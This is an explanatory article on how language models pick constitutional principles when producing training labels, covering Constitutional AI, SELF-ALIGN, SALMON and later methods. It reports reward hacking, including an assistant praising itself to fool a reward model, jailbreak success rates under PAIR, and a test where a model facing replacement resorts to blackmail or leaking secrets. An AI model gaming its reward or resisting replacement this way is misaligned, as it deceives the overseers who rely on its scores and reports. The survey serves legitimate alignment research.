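# Letting a labeling model choose which constitutional principles apply

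## What does it mean for a model to choose its own principles?

In self-selection, a language model that is producing training data is given a constitution and decides which of its principles apply to each case. A constitution is a written list or document of principles, each stating something a good answer does or avoids, such as "be candid about what you do not know". The case may be a user's question to answer or a pair of answers to compare. Developers use the resulting answers and verdicts to train a model, often a later version of the same one, so the choice of principles affects how that model behaves.

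### How an assistant learns which answers are better

Every chat assistant begins as a base model, which developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Because a base model only continues text, it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to reply.

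Good answers are expensive to write. It is cheaper to show someone two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Since nobody can label every answer an assistant might give, developers train a second model on the labels. This reward model gives a score to any answer. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, lay out the usual mathematics, which treats the difference between two scores as a statement about odds:

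P(answer 1 is better than answer 2) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible.

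Reinforcement learning comes next. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The assistant can learn to score well without answering well (reward hacking), so developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. The labeling model, or labeler, is the language model that produces the training data, either by writing answers or by picking the better of two.

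A label records a choice but not the reason for it, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. This is true whoever supplies the label. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had already complained in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels, and that no one can grasp their combined effect. A constitution is meant to help by stating the aims of training in a few sentences that anyone can read. How much it helps depends on how the labeler uses those sentences to choose a label.

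### Constitutional AI and the random draw

Bai and colleagues wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests and explain why, without using human labels about harm. They wrote two lists of sixteen principles, one for criticizing a single answer and one for comparing two answers.

The first half of the method uses the critique list. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. For each reply, they drew one principle at random and had the model criticize the reply under that principle and revise it. They did this four times per prompt, drawing again each time, over 182,831 prompts, and then fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second half, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. The researchers gave a labeling model both answers and one principle drawn at random from the comparison list, and had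 it pick A or B. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two letters as the preference label. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Four years later, researchers still contrast their own methods with the random draw. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Constitutional AI as training on one sampled principle at a time, whereas its own method trains a model to conform to a whole set.

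The trouble with a random draw is easy to see in a case from the 2022 paper. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose. Take three of the sixteen critique principles, in paraphrase:

- Does the reply contain anything inappropriate for young children?
- Is the reply misogynistic or otherwise gender-biased?
- Does the reply help with crimes such as theft or hacking?

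Only the principle about crime addresses the problem with the reply. The one about children might, at a stretch, lead to milder wording. The one about gender bias is counterproductive here, because its full text instructs the model to argue as strongly as it can that the reply could be read as misogynistic. A model that follows this instruction has to make something up. Bai and colleagues report that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Drawing principles that don't fit the reply may be part of the reason, though they did not test this.

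With these three principles, a draw misses two times out of three, so four independent draws all miss with probability (2/3)⁴, or about one in five. If only one principle in a list of sixteen fitted, four draws would all miss 77% of the time. A comparison label gets a single draw, which would miss 94% of the time from that list.

The paper's appendix contains what looks like a mistake. A user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. By the third revision, the reply is reasonable. It calls theft illegal and harmful, and it suggests food banks and assistance programs. The fourth critique is that discussing illegality may be too intense for young children, though nothing in the prompt suggests a child. The fourth revision then drops the statement that theft is illegal. The paper does not record which principle was used at that step, but it was probably the one about young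 children.

Still, the random draw did less damage than one would expect from the arithmetic. Most of the sixteen critique principles are general questions, in slightly different words, about whether the reply is harmful, unethical or illegal, so the model could fault the wifi reply under nearly any of them. The forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment* says the repetition is deliberate and keeps the result from depending on one phrasing. Bai and colleagues also found that varying the principle across labels gave a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout, though they call this a qualitative impression. The number of principles did not significantly affect the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. The 2022 experiment is therefore weak evidence about random draws from lists of narrow, specific principles, where drawing one that doesn't apply would do more damage.

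When a principle doesn't apply to a case, the resulting label depends on the labeler, which must still choose A or B and can't say that the principle is irrelevant. A well-calibrated labeler would split its probability about evenly, and the reward model would learn very little from the label. A labeler that reasons in writing before it picks tends to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found this overconfidence in general, not just with irrelevant principles, and restricted such labels to between 40% and 60%. Whether or not they intended it, this also limits the harm from confident labels based on irrelevant principles.

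### Four arrangements

A developer who wants a better method than picking principles at random has several options. All of them could be described as "the model applies a constitution", but they differ in who decides which principles are relevant and in whether anyone can check that decision afterwards.

**Picking from a fixed list.** The labeler receives all the principles and lists the ones that bear on the case before it answers or compares answers. For the wifi request, it would write that the principle about crime applies. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach with sixteen rules in its method, SELF-ALIGN. A statement that a principle does or does not bear on the case is a relevance judgment, and the principles the model lists as the ones it is applying are its named principles.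 Because the named principles are written down, a person can disagree with them, but they may not be what actually decides the verdict.

**Silent application.** The labeler again sees the whole list, but goes straight to its answer or verdict. The method in *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins this way. In the paper's example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect the family. The model receives the question with an instruction to conform to all four of these principles: consider all perspectives on culturally divisive issues, keep to the limits of an assistant's role, ask when context is missing, and be concise. Its first reply lists types of dealer and advises checking local law, but a reader can only guess which principles influenced it.

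*Reflect* then has the model rate its own reply from 1 to 5 on every principle and revise if any rating falls below 3. This makes some of the judgment visible, but the ratings measure how well the reply conforms to each principle, not whether the principle is relevant. A reply can earn a 5 because it honors the principle or because the principle's subject never came up. Bell and colleagues dropped the ratings in the later Reflect-Reasoning method. The model instead reasons briefly about which principles, if any, a revision could serve better, which is much closer to picking principles from a list.

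**Writing fresh criteria.** The labeler writes a rubric, a short list of checkable criteria for one prompt. For the wifi request, the rubric might require that the answer name no tool for breaking in, mention that unauthorized access may be illegal, and suggest a lawful way to get online. The rubric may not be based on a constitution. In that case the labeler can't choose the wrong principle from a list, but it can still overlook a criterion, and there is no list to check the rubric against.

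**Outside selection.** Something other than the labeler chooses. In Constitutional AI it is chance. In SALMON it is chance with a thumb on the scale, since the designers made certain principles more likely for certain kinds of prompt. It could also be a separate program. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) has a notation that makes the division of labor explicit. Each rule i in a pool has a rater ψᵢ, which scores an answer between 0 and 1, and a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the rule counts for this sample and 0 if it does not. The answer's overall score is the average over the rules that are switched on:

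φ = Σ sᵢψᵢ / Σ sᵢ

The two answers' scores then determine the preference label. Setting the switches and rating the answers are separate tasks in this formula, so different models can do them.

Real systems mix these approaches. To make training data for Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues drew between 8 and 15 principles at random from a larger pool, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identify which of those the draft could follow better.

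### Three steps between a constitution and a verdict

Choosing principles is only the first step for a labeler given two answers and a list of principles. Clifford and colleagues have a model vote A, B, or "not applicable" on each principle, and a further rule then turns the votes into one verdict. Labeling therefore involves deciding which principles apply, deciding which answer each one favors, and combining the votes. A labeler can get any of these steps wrong while doing the others well.

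For example, suppose answer A to the gun question names three kinds of dealer and says to check local law, while answer B asks only which country the user lives in.

A labeling model has to judge which principles are relevant to a case. When a user asks where to shop for a gun, the principle about culturally divisive issues may not apply, even though gun ownership is divisive. The labeler can err by applying an irrelevant principle or by failing to name a relevant one, which is called an omission. One omission may be an accident. If a model regularly fails to notice something that matters in a certain kind of case, it has a blind spot, and collecting more labels from the same model will not correct it.

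After a labeler decides that a principle applies, it must still decide which answer the principle favors. For example, the principle about concise and direct answers may rightly apply when answer B is shorter but answer A is more direct. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favored only about 72% of the time. Two runs of the same model agreed about 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models is noise, and some comes from differences in how the models interpret the principle.

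*Combination.* The principle about missing context favors B. If the labeler has decided that concision favors A, the two principles conflict, and a plain list gives no rule for resolving the conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of resolving such conflicts with the principles held fixed. One took a simple majority of the votes. The other was silent application, in which a judge model saw the full list and gave a single verdict. The two methods agreed on 73% of comparisons, and on 78% after the researchers improved the wording of the principles. With the original wording, the judge matched the datasets' own labels somewhat more often than the majority did, 64.5% against 60.7%. The researchers think the judge fills gaps in the list with its own background preferences. If so, part of its accuracy comes from those preferences rather than from the constitution.

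These figures may not apply to a constitution that people wrote in advance, because the principles were inferred from existing preference data. The models were also small or no longer current by the time of publication. Stronger labelers may well agree more, but they cannot recover a ranking of the principles if the list never included one.

Of the three steps, the random draw in Constitutional AI left only direction to the labeler. Chance replaced the relevance judgment, and each label used a single principle, so there was nothing to combine. Principles were weighed against one another only later and implicitly, as the reward model averaged over many thousands of labels. With self-selection, the labeler also judges relevance and usually handles combination.

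### Constitutions in use

At least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, now relies on a model's own reading of its constitution. In January 2026 it replaced its earlier list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a long explanatory document. According to the accompanying announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude itself uses the document to construct training data, including rankings of possible responses and responses in line with the document's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains seven absolute prohibitions but otherwise favors judgment over strict rules, and Claude is meant to weigh its priorities together instead of applying them in strict order. Claude therefore has to decide much of what is relevant. The announcement does not explain how Claude produces the rankings, or whether it names the passages it bases them on.

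## How does a model name its rules before it answers?

In SELF-ALIGN, published in 2023, Sun and colleagues had a model write down the numbers of the rules that apply to a question before answering it. They used the method to turn Meta's base model LLaMA-65b into an assistant called Dromedary. They wanted to do this without output from an existing assistant such as ChatGPT, and with very little human labor. People wrote fewer than 300 lines for the whole project: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked demonstrations.

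### Writing the questions

LLaMA generated most of its own prompts using a procedure called Self-Instruct. It started from 175 human-written instructions and repeatedly generated new ones, while a filter removed repeats and poor attempts. This produced 267,597 prompts.

Prompts made this way tend to miss the questions that an assistant is likely to get wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore listed 20 types of question that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer, or may answer with false facts, such as questions about future events, today's weather, the law, or a random private person. They used LLaMA to generate topics for each type and then matching questions, which added 99,121 prompts. The researchers call this red-teaming, which usually means deliberately searching for inputs that a model handles badly. Most of their types test for missing knowledge or context, and only a few concern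 harm.

### Sixteen rules and five demonstrations

Each question then went at the end of a long fixed prompt. The prompt describes an assistant code-named Watson that must follow sixteen numbered one-sentence rules, each with a short label. Under rule 1 (ethical), Watson should steer users away from illegal or harmful topics. It should also admit when it doesn't know something (rule 7, candor) and recite relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia (rule 8, knowledge recitation). Rule 13 is to explain things step by step, and rule 14 is to give both sides of a controversy. A few rules are closer to facts than to norms. Rule 9 (static) states that Watson has no real-time information, and rule 15 (creative) states that it can write poems, programs and so on.

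The prompt lists the rules and then gives five demonstrations, each containing a user's question, a passage labeled "internal thoughts", and an answer. LLaMA continues the pattern for the new question, producing thoughts and an answer without additional training (in-context learning). The thoughts follow a formula: the assistant is helpful, ethical and reliable; the user is asking about a given topic; the following rules apply.

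In the first demonstration, the user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that the question concerns 2025 but its knowledge ends in 2021, and concludes, "I should follow rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor), 12 (dated knowledge)." It then answers that its knowledge stops in September 2021, so it can't predict who will be president. It adds that Joe Biden held the office at that time and suggests checking a current source. Rule 12 accounts for the date, rule 7 for the admission of ignorance, and rule 3 for the extra information. But the researchers wrote the whole example, including the thoughts, so it shows the behavior they wanted and isn't evidence of what LLaMA did.

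### What the model has to know about itself

The wording of the question doesn't make rule 12 relevant, since "Who was president in 2015?" has the same form and doesn't call for it. To pick rule 12, the model has to compare the year in the question with the date when its training data ends, and a base model can't be relied on to know that date. Sun and colleagues wrote that date into the prompt. The opening lines describe Watson as trained before September 2021, and rule 12 repeats the year. When they adapted the prompt for a newer base model in SALMON, they changed the year to 2022 by hand.

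Whether a rule is relevant therefore depends partly on the model. An assistant whose training data runs into 2026 should just answer the question about 2025, and invoking rule 12 would be a mistake.

Rule 7 is harder because nobody can give the model a list of everything it knows. For each question, the model has to judge whether it has the information or is about to make it up. In one demonstration, the user asks about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author. The assistant classes him as an ordinary person in its thoughts, then asks for more context. Yet when the researchers asked the finished Dromedary the same question, it described a computer science professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Sun and colleagues publish this response as an example of a violation of the candor rule.

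In the other published failure, Dromedary answered a question about today's weather in New York by reciting the city's population and land area. It seems to have applied rule 8 when it needed rule 9, but we can't check because the finished model no longer wrote down its rules.

### Which rules LLaMA picked

Sun and colleagues counted how often LLaMA named each rule while it was producing the training data. On the ordinary prompts, it often named rules 5 (reasoning), 13 (step-by-step) and 15 (creative). On the red-teaming prompts, it named rules 8 (knowledge recitation) and 14 (balanced perspectives) more often. This is roughly what one would hope for, since many of the red-teaming types concern history, geography, art or personal values. None of the five demonstrations cites rule 14, so LLaMA must have taken that rule from the list rather than imitating a demonstration.

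Still, the counts only show that the choice of rules varied with the kind of question. Sun and colleagues did not score whether the model chose the right rules for any particular question. Some of the pattern is a little worrying, because they designed the red-teaming prompts to include questions that a model may answer with false facts, and rule 8 encourages the model to answer such questions from memory.

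The paper's appendix gives one example for each rule. The researchers label these examples as cherry-picked, so they are presumably better than average, but at least three of the choices look wrong:

- A user asks for steps to pack for a tropical trip. LLaMA names rule 16, on the grounds that packing is "operational for a computer", and doesn't name rule 13, about working step by step.
- A user asks for a paragraph about the assistant's family. LLaMA names rule 10 (clarification), then asks for no clarification and explains that it has no family.
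- A user asks for something positive the assistant experienced today. LLaMA names rules 3 (helpful) and 4 (question assessment). The answer opens by saying that it is a static model without sensors, which is rule 9, and then says that it has learned many new things and helped many people today.

The omission in the last one matters because rules 7 and 9 both count against the false claim. In the other two, the answer is acceptable even though the named rules don't fit, which is a reason to doubt that the named rules always determine the answer. A later section covers that question.

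### Deleting the rules again

After discarding low-quality responses, the researchers had 258,878 question-and-answer pairs, about 71% of the prompts they started with. Ordinary prompts produced 191,628 of the pairs and red-teaming produced 67,250. The researchers then removed the principles, demonstrations and internal thoughts, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on what was left, a step they call principle engraving. The engraved model answers questions directly, with no list of rules in its prompt.

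Engraving makes the assistant cheaper to run and leaves more room for conversation. Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA did with the full prompt. However, the deployed assistant doesn't name any rules, so developers have no record of them for its answers. Anyone with the training data can still look up which rules LLaMA named for a given question there.

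A final stage dealt with answers that were too short or that recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. The researchers prompted the engraved model to write long answers, collected 358,777 of them, and trained LLaMA on these. The engraved model did not select rules at this stage, so the final Dromedary learned from the rules indirectly, through a model trained on answers written under them.

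### How well it worked in 2023

The final Dromedary scored 83% on a set of about 200 comparisons that test whether a model can pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. Plain LLaMA scored 77% and ChatGPT 87%. Nearly all of Dromedary's gain over LLaMA was in harmlessness, which rose from 71% to 91%. Honesty rose from 72% to 74%, or about one more correct answer out of around 50. That is odd, because several rules are about admitting limits and three of the five demonstrations cite rule 7, while none cites the ethical rule.

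Dromedary improved on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Its share of truthful answers rose from 57% to 72%, and its share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 53% to 61%. Vicuna, a much smaller model trained on conversations with ChatGPT, reached 84% on both measures. When GPT-4 judged answers to general chat questions, it rated Dromedary above OpenAI's older Text-Davinci-003 but below ChatGPT and Vicuna.

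A few months later, in 2023, Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with LLaMA-2-70b. They added a seventeenth rule (reply in the user's language) and a sixth demonstration, and took about 150,000 prompts from public collections instead of generating them. Before any reinforcement learning, the resulting model, Dromedary-2, scored 6.91 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades. LLaMA-2-Chat, for which Meta had collected over 1.4 million human preference labels, scored 6.88.

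None of these results shows that naming the rules helped, because Dromedary differs from LLaMA in its training questions, demonstrations and rules as well as its internal thoughts. Sun and colleagues justify the thoughts by citing other work on step-by-step reasoning, and they leave testing the effect of adding or removing particular principles to future work. They also warn that Dromedary sometimes invents information in violation of its principles, and they caution against treating the method as a firm guardrail.

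### Does the length of the list still matter?

The rules and demonstrations took up around 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and LLaMA could handle only about 2,000 at once. The researchers capped the thoughts and answer at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and kept the name Watson in the prompt partly because it used fewer tokens than Dromedary. Each added rule would have left less room for the answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this as a disadvantage compared with Constitutional AI, which draws its principles at random and so can use a list of any length.

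That limit is gone, and LLaMA-2 doubled the context window within months. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model an eight-section specification with full explanations, adapted partly from Claude's constitution, and had it answer with the whole document in its context. The explanations seem to be worth including, because training on the model's answers reduced misbehavior less when the researchers cut the document down to the titles of its principles. SELF-ALIGN's one-sentence rules were closer to those titles than to the full explanations.

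But a long list has other drawbacks, even when it fits. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that including a comprehensive policy slows responses, and that a model may miss the one instruction that matters. A list may also distract a model from whatever isn't on it. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspect that models given detailed safety rules concentrated on the listed hazards and let other harmful requests through.

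### Successors that keep the reasoning

The best-known successor, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), instead keeps the internal thoughts in the training data. The developers put the relevant safety rules in a model's prompt, and the model refers to them as it reasons toward an answer. The developers then remove the rules from the data, so the trained model learns to recall them and reason about them each time it answers, without being given them in the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher for an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses.

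OpenAI's method also judges relevance in two steps. The prompts are first sorted by safety category, and the model is then given rules tailored to that category. This makes the model's task easier, but if the category is wrong, the relevant rule may not be among those it is given.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built an open version of the same idea. GPT-4o sorted 40,961 harmful requests into eight categories, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered each one under the policy for its category. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they then checked the choice of rules. GPT-4o graded every response from 0 to 10 on safety, on sound reasoning, and on whether it applied only the relevant rules. About 6% of the responses (2,368) got full marks on all three. A response could fail for reasons other than its choice of rules, and Wang and colleagues do not break the figure down, so it doesn't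 show how often DeepSeek-R1 chose badly. The relevance criterion penalizes a response for citing an irrelevant rule, but its wording doesn't cover leaving out a relevant one.

The recent method most similar to SELF-ALIGN is a baseline in SIGMA. Zhang and colleagues had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B write its own prompts, gave it the whole specification, and told it to cite the relevant sections before answering. They then trained the same model on its reasoning and answers with the specification removed. In one of their tests, the model manages a company's email and is about to be replaced, and they measure how often it resorts to blackmail, leaking secrets or murder. This training reduced the average rate from 79.1% to 11.6%. The full SIGMA method, which adds harder training tasks and keeps only the best of sixteen attempts at each, reduced it to 3.8%.

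Those are large effects from a model's reading of its own rules, but they had very little outside checking because Qwen judged its own compliance. In a pilot for the baseline, Qwen passed every answer in the sample, so the researchers dropped that filter.

Other variants change when the model uses principles or where it gets them. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025), the model answers first. If its answer differs too much from a reference answer, the model proposes principles that might bring the two closer and critiques its answer under each. In *SPRI* (2025), the model writes principles for each case, starting from a few examples. Replacing those examples with generic principles lowered performance about as much as removing them. A list as general as SELF-ALIGN's may therefore add little on specialized tasks.

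### Does naming the rules help?

A clean test would give one model the same questions and the same list of rules each time, and vary only whether it names the relevant rules before answering. The experiments below all change something else too, but some come close to this design.

Jin and colleagues tried three set-ups without training. In the first, the model answered as usual. In the second, it had to reason over a detailed list of rules and cite the ones that applied. In the third, it got a brief general rule with a few example cases. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded under PAIR, an automated method for getting around a model's safeguards.

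| Model | No safety prompt | Cite detailed rules | Brief rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

Citing rules helped only Deepthought, the one model of the three built for reasoning, and made both LLaMA models much easier to attack. It also made all three less helpful on harmless requests, perhaps because they reacted to alarming words in safe questions, such as one about how to "eliminate jobs" at a company. These are small models from 2024, and the first set-up contained no rules, so the damage could come from the rules, the reasoning or the citing. But the results are a good reason not to assume that naming rules is harmless when the model is weak, and LLaMA-65b was weaker than any current labeler.

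*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) reports a more favorable result. Its method has a model reason about a set of behavioral rules and a set of safety rules, and then revise its answer against both. The version with none of these steps did worst, and each step alone helped only slightly. This supports explicit reasoning about rules in general, but the model works through whole sets of rules and doesn't have to pick out the relevant ones.

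There is better evidence on whether the reasoning should stay in the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on their 1,000 best examples, with and without the reasoning. For three models that already reasoned before answering, removing it lowered the average safety score by 18.5 points. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better without it, gaining 14.3 points over their starting scores instead of 10.7. LLaMA-65b didn't already reason before answering, so Sun and colleagues were probably right to delete the reasoning. Doing the same with a modern reasoning model would probably make it less safe. But DeepSeek-R1 had reasoned about the rules when it wrote the answers used in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether that reasoning improved the answers.

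Zhang and colleagues instead switched off reasoning after training. Their fine-tuned model's misbehavior rate on the email test rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The untrained model's rate without reasoning was 84.0%, so more than half of the improvement remained even when the model wrote down no rules. Reinforcement learning lowered a second version's rate to 9.0% with reasoning on. In the published excerpts, the fine-tuned model cites sections of the specification as relevant, while the reinforcement-learning version reasons about the ethics of the situation. The two versions were also trained differently, but the second version's results suggest that a model can improve a great deal without citing its rules by name.

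## Who picks the principle in a principle-following reward model?

In SELF-ALIGN, the model named the rules that applied. SALMON's reward model, by contrast, only follows the principles it is given. When Sun and colleagues trained it, a random draw and a formula determined which principle decided each label. When they used it, they drew principles at random again and added a few that they wrote by hand to stop unwanted behavior.

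In Constitutional AI, the reward model learns from the labels without seeing the principles behind them. Sun and colleagues put the principles into the reward model's input, next to the prompt and the answer, so the same answer can score well under one principle and badly under another. They call this an instructable reward model. Its main attraction is that when developers spot a problem during reinforcement learning, they can add a sentence about it instead of collecting new labels.

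### How SALMON labels a pair of answers

The labeler was Dromedary-2 as it stood before reinforcement learning. It wrote two answers to each of about 9,800 public prompts, then compared them under ten principles, one at a time. The principles have short names such as Concise, Ethical, Specific, Creative and Multilingual. For each one, the researchers measured how much more probable the labeler made one answer's letter than the other's. Models often lean toward whichever answer comes first, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged:

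dₖ = ½ (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, with answer 1 shown first) + ½ (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, with answer 2 shown first)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the labeler gives to answers 1 and 2 under principle k. A positive dₖ means the labeler prefers answer 1. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2 means about 7.4 to 1. A fixed bias toward whichever answer comes first adds to the difference in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, so it cancels out.

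To make a training example, the researchers drew a random subset S of the principles and replaced some of them with negative versions, which ask for the opposite. Let εₖ be −1 for a negated principle and +1 otherwise. A single principle, m, then decides the label:

m = the principle in S with the largest |dₖ|

answer 1 is better if εₘdₘ > 0, and answer 2 is better if εₘdₘ < 0

The paper works through an example with three principles. For simplicity, it gives each answer a round score instead of using log probabilities.

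| Principle drawn | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Difference | After negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

The two answers differ most on the ethical principle, so that principle determines the label. Answer 2 is more ethical, but this example negates the principle, so answer 1 wins. Without the negation, answer 2 would have won, even though answer 1 scores higher on both of the other principles.

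Negating principles makes the reward model's scores depend on the principles it is given, because the same two answers can have opposite labels in different examples. Sun and colleagues also found that negation helped the model understand prohibitions. Negation works less well when the negative version of a principle isn't its true opposite. For example, the negative version of Concise is an instruction to avoid addressing the task at all. A long-winded answer still addresses the task, but flipping the sign of its Concise score gives it credit for avoiding the task.

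### Confidence in place of relevance

The procedure doesn't check whether a principle applies, but the formula tends to favor relevant ones. If the question and both answers are in English, the Multilingual principle gives the labeler no basis for preferring either answer. Its score difference should therefore be near zero, and any principle that separates the answers will outrank it. This improves on drawing a single principle, as Constitutional AI does, because with several principles it may be enough for one of them to fit.

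However, the labeler's confidence depends on how easily it can tell the answers apart, which may have little to do with how much the principle matters. Suppose a user asks when a treaty was signed. Answer 1 gives the right year in one plain sentence, and answer 2 gives the wrong year in a lively paragraph. The draw contains the principles about honesty, engagement and creativity. A labeler that isn't sure of the date might produce hypothetical differences of +0.3, −1.2 and −2.0. Creativity is irrelevant to a question of fact, but it has the largest difference, so it sets the label in favor of the wrong answer.

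Taking the largest difference also favors large errors. Suppose the relevant principle produces a correct but modest difference, and each of two irrelevant principles has an independent 10% chance of producing a larger, spurious one. An irrelevant principle will then set the label 19% of the time, and if spurious differences are equally likely to point either way, about half of those labels will be wrong. Adding more irrelevant principles makes this worse. Averaging the differences would reduce the effect of a single large error, but several small errors could then outweigh the relevant principle.

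One test by Sun and colleagues suggests that the labeler's preferences depended only weakly on what they asked it to judge, though they did not count how often an irrelevant principle determined the label. They used pairs of answers from Anthropic that people had compared for helpfulness. The labeler agreed with people on 68.4% of these pairs when asked which answer was more helpful, and on 67.2% when asked which was more harmless. On pairs that people had compared for harmlessness, the figures were 44.2% and 54.3%, so even when asked about harmlessness, it did only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The more helpful answer may often be the more harmless one too, which would partly explain why the two questions gave similar results. But if a labeler's general preference for an answer carries over from one principle to the next, it can easily be confident under a principle that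 doesn't apply.

The reward model also learns something about which principles are relevant from these labels. Its instructions list the drawn principles and state that a good answer should meet all of them, but the label reflects only the principle with the largest difference between the two answers. To predict the label, the reward model has to identify that principle. It therefore learns to weigh the listed principles, though it can't choose the list and its output doesn't show how it weighs them.

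### Drawing principles during reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote a second list of 14 principles and drew three at random for each prompt. One of the 14, Candor, tells the assistant to explain what is wrong with a question that makes no sense. Random selection would leave Candor out for about 79% of prompts with a false premise.

The researchers made two exceptions, drawing the principle about consistent reasoning more often for reasoning prompts and the ethical principle more often for red-teaming prompts. These are relevance judgments, but people made them once for a whole class of prompts. They made a similar judgment about length when they adjusted the reward to favor longer answers to general questions and penalize them on reasoning questions.

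Dromedary-2 improved from 6.91 to 7.37 on MT-Bench during this stage, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 89% to 98%. How much the principles contributed is unclear. The length bonus may have helped on MT-Bench, since the researchers note that models like its grader tend to prefer longer answers. The reward model had also trained on 160,000 existing human comparisons from Anthropic, although the paper lists Dromedary-2 as using no preference annotations.

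Tests of the reward model are more informative about the choice of principles. Before its training on principles, the plain reward model agreed with people on 71.8% of the helpfulness pairs and 70.3% of the harmlessness pairs. After that training, the instructable model scored 72.1% and 64.1% when given helpfulness principles, and 59.2% and 71.2% when given safety principles. So the model follows the principles it receives, and more closely than its labeler did. But compared with the plain model, the right principles raised agreement by less than one point, while the wrong ones lowered it by 6 points on the harmlessness pairs and nearly 13 on the helpfulness pairs.

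Sun and colleagues list the random draw among SALMON's limitations. They observe that how well a principle works can depend on the problem, and they call for research on adaptive selection. Researchers have since trained separate models to select principles, and a later section compares that approach with self-selection.

### The cost of a missing principle

In early experiments, the assistant learned three tricks that raised its score without improving its answers. It gave high-level advice instead of a solution, added unnecessary lessons after solving a math problem, and praised itself. The researchers wrote a principle against each trick and gave these principles to the reward model along with the three random ones.

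They then tested the self-praise principle directly by adding a few sentences to one answer in each helpfulness pair, evidently the worse one. These sentences described the response as helpful, natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific. The table shows how often each judge still picked the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | Original pairs | With self-praise added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model, no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
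| Instructable, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Instructable, safety principles | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Instructable, principle against self-comment | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Labeler, asked for the more helpful answer | 68.4% | 20.0% |
| Labeler, asked for the more harmless answer | 67.2% | 19.1% |

Omitting one principle lowered the score by over 70 points here. That is close to a worst case, since the researchers designed the added text to fool the judge. The 89.8% also overstates how well the model was judging. It is far above the 69.8% on the original pairs, probably because the model could find the worse answer just by looking for the praise.

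The plain reward model was much harder to fool than the instructable one with general principles, so training on principles seems to have made the model more vulnerable. The labeler was about as easy to fool as the instructable model, which may have learned the weakness from its labels. The praise also uses several words that appear in SALMON's principles, and a model that rewards signs of accuracy and specificity may also reward an answer for claiming to be accurate and specific.

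Better selection from the list would not have fixed this, because neither of SALMON's standard lists contains a principle about self-praise. People added one only after they saw the assistant exploit its absence.

### Principles from the user

Sun and colleagues showed that their reward model responds to new principles, but they did not test this systematically. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) set out to do so in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as favoring clear language without jargon. They trained a reward model on 150 of them and kept the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench, which tests whether the model can follow principles not used in training.

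For the benchmark, ten language models wrote answers that tried to follow a given principle. Four models, in some cases ones that had also written answers, then scored and ranked them. An algorithm looked for the longest ranking in which at least three of the four judges supported the order of every pair, and two people checked each result. The researchers produced the training data in a similar way, but without the human check. They then used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to reason about a principle before scoring and ranking a group of answers.

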